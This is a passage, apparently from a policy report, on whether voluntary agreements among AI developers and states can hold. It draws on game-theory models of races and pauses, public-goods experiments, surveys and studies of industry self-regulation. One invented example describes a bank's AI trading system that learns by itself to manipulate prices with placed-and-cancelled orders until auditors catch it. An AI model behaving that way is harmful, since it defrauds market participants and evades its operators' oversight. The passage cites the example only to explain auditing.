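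The number of actors that will stay in a voluntary agreement depends on a model's assumptions about costs and benefits. In an example from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. Three countries sign, and they achieve about 12 percent of the possible gain over having no agreement. Under other assumptions, the stable number can be anything from none to all. A more robust finding is that a voluntary agreement among many actors adds little when actors gain a lot from free riding.

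Barrett's model generously assumes that every signatory keeps its word. He finds that even this would not solve the problem, because countries can still refuse to sign. He argues that a threat strong enough to stop a country from leaving will also stop it from cheating, because cheating can do no more harm than leaving. But the threat deters cheating only if the other members can see what each one does. An AI company that signs and secretly skips its safety tests may keep a member's reputation and still save the money it would have spent on them, in which case pretending to join is better for it than refusing.

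Barrett also warns against applying his results to companies without care. Companies can sign a contract that a court can enforce if the law allows them to cooperate, but they may not be able to negotiate openly if competition law forbids it. So the prediction of a small, weak coalition applies best to agreements between states and to pure self-regulation. When a law backs the rules, as in co-regulation, a company no longer saves the whole 3.5 by staying out.

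### Thresholds and whether anyone believes them

The obvious remedy is a participation threshold, such as a rule that the agreement takes effect only if all ten actors join. A single refusal would then leave every actor with 0 instead of 6.5, so all ten should sign.

But if one refuses anyway, the other nine can get 5.5 each by going ahead without it, or nothing by sticking to the threshold. They will be tempted to rewrite the agreement, and if they do, the holdout gets 9. An actor that expects this has a good reason to refuse. Barrett therefore counts only threats that members would still want to carry out after a refusal. With these numbers, the highest believable threshold is four.

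Other economists have been more hopeful. If the actors interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, a threat to end cooperation permanently after one defection can in theory keep any number of them cooperating. Barrett again objects that, after a defection, they would all prefer to resume cooperating. He adds that most treaties have more parties than their thresholds require, which suggests that the threshold mainly helps countries coordinate and does little to deter free riders.

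### Exclusive benefits and climate clubs

A benefit that only members receive can remove the reason to stay out. An actor that makes the effort gives up 3.5 and gets 1 back, a net loss of 2.5. If members who make the effort receive a further 2.5 that outsiders do not, joining leaves an actor exactly as well off as staying out, whatever the others do. Barrett assumes that a country joins if doing so does not make it worse off, so all ten join. If the benefit is even slightly above 2.5, joining is strictly better and the assumption is unnecessary.

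Somebody has to supply that benefit. A penalty of 2.5 on outsiders has the same effect on their decision, but nobody incurs it once everyone has joined.

A smaller benefit can reduce membership. If it is 1, each member's net burden falls to 2.5, and three members will carry on by themselves, so the fourth leaves. The total falls from 26 to 22.5, even counting the benefit. At a benefit of 2, membership falls to two, and at 2.5 it jumps to ten. The jump is sudden because all the actors in the model are identical. Real companies differ, so they would probably join a few at a time. Still, a modest reward may mostly go to companies that would have joined without it.

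In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested the idea with a more realistic model of 15 countries and regions. Club members agree to charge at least a certain price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tried four carbon prices, each with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 percent.

With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the gains from cooperation, and at $50 it took about 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not get every region to join. At moderate tariff rates, the $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join.

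A stricter rule needs a larger benefit reserved for members, and a strict rule with a weak penalty can achieve less than a mild rule. A partnership that asks a frontier developer to test a model before release is probably closer to the $25 price, while a pause that asks it to stop training is probably closer to the $100 price or beyond it. The regions that stayed out most often were those where compliance was expensive. South Africa, which emits a lot of carbon for the size of its economy, joined in 45 percent of the cases with a tariff, compared with 88 percent for Canada. In AI, the equivalent might be a developer that is behind and can catch up only by staying out, or one that publishes its model weights.

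However, the club depends on small tariffs benefiting the countries that impose them. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside it with a tariff of 4 percent. Much of the change comes from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. Most sanctions don't benefit those who impose them. A supplier that refuses to sell chips to a holdout loses a customer, and barring a holdout's model from a market deprives local businesses of a product they wanted. Holdouts would therefore know that members of an AI club would find it harder to keep up their penalties.

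Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. A large state that objected to an AI club could retaliate by restricting access to its minerals, markets or chipmaking equipment. Still, Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from free riding on the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

A club also can't stop outsiders from getting some of its benefits, such as a lower risk of disaster or an open-weight model that a member has published. It can reserve others for its members, such as a certification mark, government contracts or shared warnings about attacks. An AI partnership has to be built around these reserved benefits, which may be worth much less to a company than a few months' lead.

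A club can set different requirements for different members. Iverson (2024) modelled a climate club with two tiers, in which second-tier countries must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. First-tier countries then have an extra reason to raise their own prices, since others will partly match them. In the model, a first tier of just the United States and the European Union was stable, and the scheme cut emissions four and a half times as much as countries would if they acted separately, though still only a third of the ideal amount. The AI equivalent would be lighter duties for smaller developers and latecomer states, tied to what the leaders actually do.

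### When one of two firms doubts the danger

In all these models, the actors agree about what they stand to gain, but AI companies and governments do not. A game with two firms shows why this disagreement matters. Each firm can be careful or fast, and the table gives the payoff to the firm choosing the row.

| | The other firm is careful | The other firm is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
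| Fast | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two firms each choose to be fast or careful. Each scores 1 point more by being fast, whatever the other does, so both are fast and score 1, although each would score 3 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) relies on this model. They reject the model because they think racing also increases the dangers to the racer itself.

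To add their objection to the example, suppose that each firm loses 2 whenever either of them is fast, because of an accident or a public backlash against the whole industry.

| | The other firm is careful | The other firm is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −2 |
| Fast | 2 | −1 |

Now a firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is being careful or being fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. But in this example the two games differ only in the size of the shared loss, and any loss greater than 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

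In a stag hunt, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With these numbers, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. Inspections and public commitments can therefore help even without penalties, because they only need to convince each firm that the other will probably be careful.

They will not help if one firm does not believe in the shared loss. That firm still sees the payoffs in the first table, so being fast is always its best choice. The other firm believes in the loss but knows its rival will be fast. It would get −2 by being careful and −1 by being fast, so it chooses to be fast too. If the loss is real, both get −1 when they could have had 3. President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, is like the doubting firm, and no assurance that rivals will slow down would change his best move.

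A penalty can make a doubter careful where persuasion fails, because the doubter doesn't have to change its mind. If a regulator fines a firm 1.5 for moving fast, being careful becomes the doubter's best choice in every case, and the other firm can then be careful too without losing out. A government can impose such a fine on a company under its authority, but no regulator has that authority over governments.

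The result also depends on whether a second fast firm adds to the loss. In the example, it adds nothing because one fast firm does all the damage. If each fast firm instead caused a separate loss of 2, so that each firm would lose 4 if both were fast, the worried firm would get −2 by being careful against a fast rival and −3 by being fast too. It should then be careful whatever the doubter does. So a company that says it must race because others are racing is assuming that its own haste would add little to the existing risk.

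*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. Four correspond to the four numbers in the table. Companies are more likely to cooperate when both benefit greatly from being careful, when a careful company loses little if its rival is fast, when a fast company gains little over a careful one, and when both do badly if both are fast. The fifth factor is trust that the others will cooperate. The factors can substitute for one another. If a careful company with a fast rival got −1.5 instead of −2, for example because some customers stayed loyal to it, the trust it needed would fall from one half to one third.

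### How much damage one refusal does

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that free riding depends on how individual efforts combine. In Barrett's model, efforts add up, and each refusal reduces everyone's benefit by the same small amount. Reporting AI accidents to a shared database and limiting the volume of AI-generated spam both work this way. If three of ten developers don't report accidents, the other seven still learn from each other's reports.

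In a weakest-link version of the problem, the same ten actors face the same cost of 3.5, but each gets 10 if all of them make the effort and nothing if even one does not. Full cooperation still yields a total of 65, but an actor that refuses now gets 0 instead of 6.5, because its refusal removes the benefit for everyone. Hirshleifer found that such problems suffer much less from free riding than those where efforts add up, and the laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) support this finding.

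Hirshleifer's result concerns actors who all want the protection, so it offers limited reassurance about preventing AI catastrophes, where the weakest link is a serious problem. One actor could still doubt the danger, make a mistake or want to do harm. If ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of one another, the chance that all ten comply is about 60 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With 72 actors, the chance that all comply would be under 3 percent. Most of those programmes could not train a frontier model, so the relevant number of actors is much smaller, but it would grow if training became cheaper.

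In a weakest-link problem, negotiators can believably set a threshold of ten, because the other nine actors would get nothing by going ahead alone and really would give up if the tenth refused. The nine would also gain a lot by paying a reluctant actor to join. If the protection were worth only 3 to one actor, it would refuse to take part at a cost of 3.5, but a payment of a little over 0.5 would persuade it, and the others stand to gain 58.5 between them. However, the prospect of payment gives every actor a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

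In other cases, most of the benefit goes to the actor who complies. Suppose the effort costs 3.5 and is worth 5 to whoever makes it and nothing to anyone else. Sensible actors will make it whether or not others do. A hospital that tests a diagnostic tool on its own patients' records is close to this case, since its results are no worse if other hospitals don't test. A partnership can work here even if half the sector stays out. Its main task is to give hospitals reliable information about which tools are worth testing and how to test them. The law may still have to protect patients, because a hospital that neglects them does not bear all the harm.

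Hirshleifer's third category is the best shot, where only the largest effort counts. A method for making AI systems reliably safe would be an example if anyone could copy it. Free riding is worst in this case because everyone can wait for somebody else to find the method. But a holdout does no damage, and one government or company with enough money and motivation could solve the problem for everybody.

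A single developer can face all of these at once. Its refusal to join may hardly matter for accident reports or hospital tools, but it may cause a rule about engineered pathogens to fail.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race for powerful AI. Several teams of varying skill compete to be first, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking less of it. The winner's level of care determines the chance that its AI causes a disaster, so each team has to weigh a better chance of winning against a greater chance of disaster if it wins.

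More teams can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Greater enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's victory than its own, can also make one more likely. The danger also increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A leader that learns a rival is close behind knows that taking much care could lose it the race, whereas a leader that doesn't know how close its rivals are may take more care.

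These results depend on the assumptions that the first team takes everything and that each team chooses its level of care once. If coming second were still profitable, or customers paid extra for a careful product, teams would have less reason to cut corners. Markets for today's AI products have several profitable suppliers, so the model fits a race for a decisive technology better than it fits ordinary competition.

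Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. As long as the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge can handle, there is no danger. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and usually more likely the further ahead the firm goes. The model has three kinds of outcome:

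- when the danger is low, both firms race
- when it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable
- when it is high, racing is no longer stable but pacing is

In this model, the leading firm stops without a law or even a contract when going further would risk too much of its own future profit, and it waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. In the intermediate range, the firms can get stuck in a race even though restraint would also be stable. A partnership could achieve the most with the least intervention in this range, because it only has to move the firms from one stable outcome to the other.

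"Low" means low for the firms, which care about their own lost profits and ignore what a disaster would do to everyone else. At the safety limit, firms prefer pacing to racing only if the average danger from racing exceeds the extra growth in profits that racing brings. Suppose profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race and by 5 percent when both keep to the pace of safety knowledge. The firms would then accept a danger of up to about 5 percent a year, which few members of the public would accept if the disaster were serious. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took account of the harm to society. Making companies legally liable for that harm would push them in the same direction.

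Faster progress in safety also favours pacing, because firms lose less by waiting. But the risk of a race remains even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Transparency makes a race more dangerous in *Racing to the precipice* but helps to prevent one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The results differ because the firms have different options. If they can only adjust how much risk to take in a single race to the finish, knowing that a rival is close makes them take more. If they can slow down and see the other do the same, transparency makes restraint safer. Embedded evaluators are therefore more likely to help if developers have already agreed on limits, or at least have time to respond to what the evaluators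 find. Publishing a ranking of who is ahead without such an agreement could make the race more dangerous.

Both of these models leave out firms that believe there is no danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes a little closer. In its small model, some players are always unsafe and others adapt to what they see, and competition can favour those who become unsafe in response to others. Most models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the contest between the United States and China, acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

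### How long a pause between two countries could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to a pause. It models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader pauses alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

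Gan's 12-month catch-up time is twice the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate. Gan took both this figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project's judgements and adjusted the model to match them. The adjusted model implies that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader. If the true share is lower, the follower will catch up sooner.

Restraint by one country can increase the danger for the world. Gan examined two domestic rules, a monthly limit on risk and a delay before using a new model for research, which resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposes. When the follower kept racing, both rules made the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raised the chance of one somewhere in the world. The rules slow the leader mostly at the end of the race, when AI is already very capable, so a less careful follower can catch up at the most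 dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid some of this problem, and slowing the follower directly gives the leader more time.

If both countries pause, each can gain because neither falls behind the other and the risk of catastrophe drops. Each would still like to advance in secret, but the agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. Even then, the countries may race if each expects the other to.

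Such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that their computing power doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. A follower that cheats at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need less than six. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months.

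The countries can extend the pause to about 25 months by carrying out matched and verified safety research while it lasts. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last almost 32 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot work from the start. The AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, has a five-year pause. The modeled durations depend on invented national payoffs and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so they are best read as comparisons. The growth in computing power deserves the most attention, because governments could limit it. A pause that also restricted new chips could last longer, though members would have to give up more.

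Gan's model includes only two countries. If a third were catching up while both stood still, they would share the leader's position, and perfect monitoring of each other would not give them more time.

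## Experiments and surveys on cooperating when others do not

In formal models, each actor does whatever benefits it most. People often behave differently, and economists have measured how much by paying volunteers to play simple games.

The standard experiment is the public goods game. In the version Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr used in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), four students each get 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the student who contributed it, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If nobody contributes, each student ends up with 20 tokens. If they all contribute everything, each gets 32. But if one student keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that student gets 44 and the others get 24.

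The 44 University of Zurich students earned an average of about $21. They had to say how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. They knew that a random draw might make these answers count for real money.

Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though most of these gave a little less than the others did. Thirteen students, about 30 percent, gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Six roughly matched what the others gave up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more.

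Purely selfish players would all have given nothing, so this is fairly good news. However, a single free rider can undo the cooperation of people who only want to match each other. Suppose three players each give the average of what the other three group members gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.3. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that something like this explains why contributions usually fall when people play the game repeatedly. The frontier developers' employees described a similar problem when they said that no company wants to slow down alone.

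Students with $21 at stake are not very representative of companies, though. Executives answer to shareholders, take advice and may have billions of dollars at stake, and AI companies differ from each other much more than four players with 20 tokens each. The experiments therefore don't show that half of AI companies are conditional cooperators. They are more useful for finding out which rules change people's behaviour when everything else stays the same.

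### Letting players punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the same game for ten rounds with a chance to punish each other and ten rounds without. After seeing what everyone had contributed, players could spend some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. The first punishment point cost one token and cut the other player's earnings for that round by 10 percent. Further points became more expensive.

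In groups that stayed together, the average contribution was 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the final round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2. Punishment also raised the average contribution when the computer reshuffled the groups every round, from 3.7 tokens to 11.5. Players in those groups had almost no chance of benefiting later from having punished someone, so selfish players would not have punished anyone, but many players did. In the stable groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of their earnings for the round.

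This supports the idea that members of a partnership will accept some loss to punish a cheat. But the design made punishment unusually easy. Players could see every contribution, and nobody could leave the group to escape a penalty. Players also never learned who had punished them, so they couldn't take revenge. A government that bars a foreign developer's models from its market can't do so anonymously, so it could face retaliation.

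### When one player stays out

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) describes an experiment in which holdouts could not be penalized. At the start of each round, four students said whether they were willing to join a body whose members had to contribute all 20 of their tokens. The volunteers learned how many had come forward, then voted on whether to form the body, which required a unanimous vote. Members shared a running cost of 2 tokens, and outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

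The table gives the earnings if outsiders contribute nothing. If there is no body and nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20 tokens.

| Volunteers | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | How often the volunteers went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 4 | 31.5 | no outsiders | 69% |

Three selfish volunteers should form the body, because each would earn 23.3 tokens instead of 20. Yet groups of three usually voted against it. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness, since members would have earned about half as much as the person who stayed out. The volunteers may also have had a more selfish reason. In comparison groups that had no chance to form a body, students contributed 12.4 tokens each in the first round and earned about 27 on average. Early on, volunteers could therefore hope to earn more by rejecting a body of three and relying on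 everyone's goodwill. By the last round, students in the comparison groups were contributing only 0.7 tokens each, so this hope was no longer realistic.

Overall, being able to form a body raised the average contribution from 5.0 tokens to 10.6, and 79 of the 95 bodies that students formed included all four group members. In a second version, in which the project paid 0.65 per token, the average rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance. Even in that version, when three students volunteered, they went ahead only 37 percent of the time. The experiment involved 164 students in Amsterdam, including the comparison groups.

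In Barrett's model, four out of ten members keep cooperating while the other six enjoy the benefits. The students' behaviour suggests that a partial agreement may be harder to start than the model implies, even when every member would gain from it. Companies may not care about fairness as students do, but they have a commercial reason to act similarly, because a rival that saves money by staying out can use it to take their customers. However, any one volunteer in this experiment could veto the body, whereas the Accord did not need unanimity. The experiment also does not test whether members keep their promises, because the computer made them contribute.

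Requiring everyone to take part may work better, even if the resulting rule is modest. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that voluntary coalitions did about as badly as pessimistic theories predict. When all the players had to join negotiations over a lowest common denominator, groups often came close to the best possible outcome. Co-regulation is similar because companies help decide what the rule requires but can't opt out of it.

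### Making trade depend on cooperation

Under Nordhaus's climate club, members would tax holdouts' exports to get them to join, on the assumption that holdouts will not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a version in which holdouts do retaliate. The experiment used 600 students in groups of five. After a first phase with no link between contributions and trade, the groups voted four times on whether to introduce one. If a group introduced the link, its contributors and non-contributors lost the gains from trading with each other.

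In the harder version, if no one else contributed, a student earned 2 points by contributing and 9 by holding out. If the other four contributed, the student earned 14 by contributing and 13 by holding out. Linking the two issues thus turned the game into a stag hunt, in which contributing was the best choice only if enough others contributed.

Barrett and Dannenberg compared two ways of introducing the link. In the first, a single player could impose it on the group, and nobody had to contribute. In the second, it took effect only if four of the five players voted for it, and those who voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds.

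When one player could decide, all 20 groups introduced the link at the first vote, but fewer than half cooperated successfully. With the threshold of four, only 40 percent of groups introduced it at first, but 75 percent had it in the last phase. In that phase, all the players in those groups contributed, compared with 72 percent of players in the groups where one player had imposed the link.

A failed start was hard to reverse. Groups whose members could impose the link on their own failed to coordinate in 18 cases, counting an easier version in which trade was worth more, and in 15 of these they either kept failing or gave up the link. But in the easier version, 15 of the 19 groups that tried the link cooperated very well even without a threshold, so a large enough exclusive benefit can make up for a weak agreement.

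For AI, this is evidence against announcing penalties on holdouts before enough countries or companies have committed. But waiting for a threshold takes time, and a partnership trying to keep up with AI may not have much. The experiment also made commitment easier than it is in reality, because a student who voted for the link could not withdraw halfway through a phase, whereas a government may break a treaty or change after an election.

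### When nobody knows where the danger begins

If everyone knows that one more step will cause a disaster, nobody wants to take it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when people know that a point of no return exists but not where it is.

In their experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip gave €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each student lost €15. They could avoid this if each bought ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 per student. If the other nine did so, a student who left out the five expensive chips would save about €5 but lose €15, so it made sense to contribute.

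In another version, the disaster point was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, one more chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the student who bought the chip, and the ordinary benefit raised the total to €0.20. An expensive chip cost €1, so a selfish student would not buy it, although it was worth €2 to the group.

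When the students knew the disaster point, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one person in each contributed much less than promised. When the students did not know the point, the average group bought 77 chips, and only one group in ten reduced the chance of disaster, to 93 percent. Before contributing, the students had made non-binding pledges. Those who did not know the disaster point pledged 15.8 chips each, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged by those who did, but bought only 7.7. A partnership that judged its success by its members' pledges would therefore have rated the less successful groups higher.

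Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm. When it could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But even the smallest loss was larger than the cost of preventing it, so this does not show what people would do if some of them thought the danger was imaginary.

AI developers don't know where the dangerous point is either. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit on training very low for this reason. A government can replace the unknown point with a definite legal limit. But exceeding that limit would not necessarily cause a disaster, so companies would need another reason to respect it, such as a penalty.

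Better science could narrow the uncertainty, but it would have to narrow it a lot. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, repeated the game with smaller ranges, using ten groups for each:

| Where the disaster point could be | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 0% |
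| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

Those groups played once and knew the range from the start. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a more realistic test, in which some groups received a warning during the game. The 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each started with $40 and would lose 90 percent of what they had left if their group did not contribute enough. At first, most groups knew only that the amount needed was between $0 and $240. After round five, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

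Without a warning, 30 percent of groups contributed at least the midpoint of $120, compared with 40 percent with the vague warning and 70 percent with the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with so few groups, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning reached the $132 that would have made them safe, although this would have cost each player just $22. Lifland points out that AI risk assessments involve contested judgement calls, which suggests that warnings about AI will be much vaguer.

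### Playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also puts human players in the role of AI companies. A computer pairs them anonymously, and in each round each player chooses SAFE or UNSAFE development. The player who has taken the most development steps by the end achieves "technological supremacy". A game lasts at least five rounds and ten on average, but the players don't know which round will be the last, so they can't plan their moves around it.

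As the title indicates, falling behind pushes players towards unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a partnership might do more good by offering lagging developers cheaper safety tests or access to customers than by asking the leader for another promise.

However, the game resembles a race for a decisive technology more than ordinary competition between suppliers. It also leaves out the negotiations, inspections and laws that a partnership would use, so it is better evidence about the pressure to cut corners than about how to relieve it.

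### What voters want from an agreement

Governments need public support for agreements that cost money, and holdouts can weaken that support. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) studied this with a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people judge imaginary agreements whose features vary at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of each feature.

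People were more willing to support a climate agreement if more countries took part. They also preferred agreements that cost less, shared the costs fairly and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. These features had similar effects in all four countries studied. Improving the design of an agreement raised American support from 29 to 47 percent, a large change but still not a majority.

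A later study, *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a carbon tax. It also found more support when several countries adopted the policy together than when one adopted it alone. So a holdout can do damage even if its own emissions or AI models are unimportant, because its absence gives voters elsewhere a reason to object.

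*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the closest equivalent for AI, a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally.

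Safety made the most difference. People chose proposals that favoured it 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation. They preferred government to companies, and international to national rules, only about a quarter as strongly. For AI in the workplace, they had no clear preference between government and company authority. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately, so a partnership would probably not offend many voters just because companies had a role in it.

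Respondents in five of the seven countries favoured international rules, but those in the two countries that matter most for frontier AI did not. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States could still reach an agreement, but neither government would be responding to strong public demand by signing one. The experiment did not vary how many countries took part, so it doesn't show whether Americans would accept stricter rules for their own companies if China refused to join.

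Ordinary opinion polls find a lot of worry about AI in the United States. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

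These answers are hard to reconcile with Trump's view that the danger is a hoax. They are less helpful for choosing between a partnership and a pause, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could support either. The questions also did not ask people to give anything up. Support for climate agreements fell as the cost rose, and support for slowing AI might fall too if the question mentioned higher prices or a Chinese lead. Even people who expect to pay may not do what they say. The students, for example, bought half the chips they had pledged.

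### What executives and policymakers say in private

For *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) interviewed 49 technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff in late 2024 and early 2025. The interviewees agreed that existing AI governance was inadequate but disagreed about what should replace it. Executives wanted clear rules but warned against rigid ones. Some admitted privately that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harmful uses of AI, though many still resisted detailed regulation.

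Carvão and colleagues propose a partnership in which government, industry and civil society agree on standards for evaluating AI systems, independent auditors certify systems that meet them, and courts and legislatures settle who is liable for harm. Leadership of the standards body would rotate so that no company could dominate it. Companies with certified systems might get faster regulatory approval or temporary protection from liability.

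They illustrate this with an invented example in which a bank's AI trading system learns by itself to manipulate prices by placing orders and then cancelling them. Outside auditors discover the manipulation, and regulators and industry then rewrite the standards to require tests for it. The example is set in a sector where a regulator can already compel a company to cooperate.

A frontier developer that doesn't want certification could ignore the first two parts and forgo the rewards. Courts could still hold it liable, provided it operated somewhere they could enforce a judgment. But temporary protection from liability is a risky reward, because it gives the companies that have joined less reason to be careful. Carvão and colleagues also acknowledge that the auditing industry they envision does not yet exist.

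The interviews show that at least some executives were dissatisfied with self-regulation before the Accord, but they don't show how many companies would accept an alternative. Forty-nine people are too few to represent an industry and a legislature, and an executive can favour regulation in private while the company lobbies against a particular bill.

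## Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Companies have been joining voluntary programmes for decades, so researchers can study what they did instead of inferring it from students' behaviour. Much of the best evidence comes from pollution control in the United States. Since 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports on toxic releases from factories that handle enough toxic chemicals. Factories outside voluntary programmes must report too, so economists can compare members with non-members.

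Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. This selection effect can make a programme look more effective than it is if careful companies are the most eager to join. But companies with pollution problems may join to improve their reputations, and then members will look bad even if the programme helps.

A before-and-after comparison with a control group subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members over the same period. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as members having older factories. The estimate is still biased if companies tend to join just as they are about to modernise anyway.

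Another remedy is an instrumental variable, which makes a company more likely to join but can affect its pollution only through joining. Suppose a trade association offered half-price membership to companies whose names began with a letter from A to M. If those companies joined more often and then polluted less, the programme would be the likely reason, because the first letter of a company's name should not otherwise affect its pollution. With real instruments, it is usually harder to rule out other effects on pollution.

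### Responsible Care, from the raw figures to the estimate

In 1989, the main American chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, one of which called for continuing reductions in pollution. Until 2002, companies assessed their own progress, with no outside certification and no penalty for falling short.

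Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 chemical plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. They weighted each plant's air pollution by its toxicity and divided it by the number of employees, a rough proxy for output. Between 1990 and 2000, this measure fell by 11.8 percent a year at plants owned by members of the industry association and by 2.6 percent a year at other plants. This comparison alone does not show that membership caused the faster decline.

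But members' plants were larger than non-members' to begin with, worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more per employee. A dirty plant often has more cheap ways to improve, so it may improve faster with or without a programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore ran a regression, which in effect compares plants that are alike in size, branch of industry, neighbourhood and recent pollution. This reversed the result, and members' plants had roughly 20 percent more pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme.

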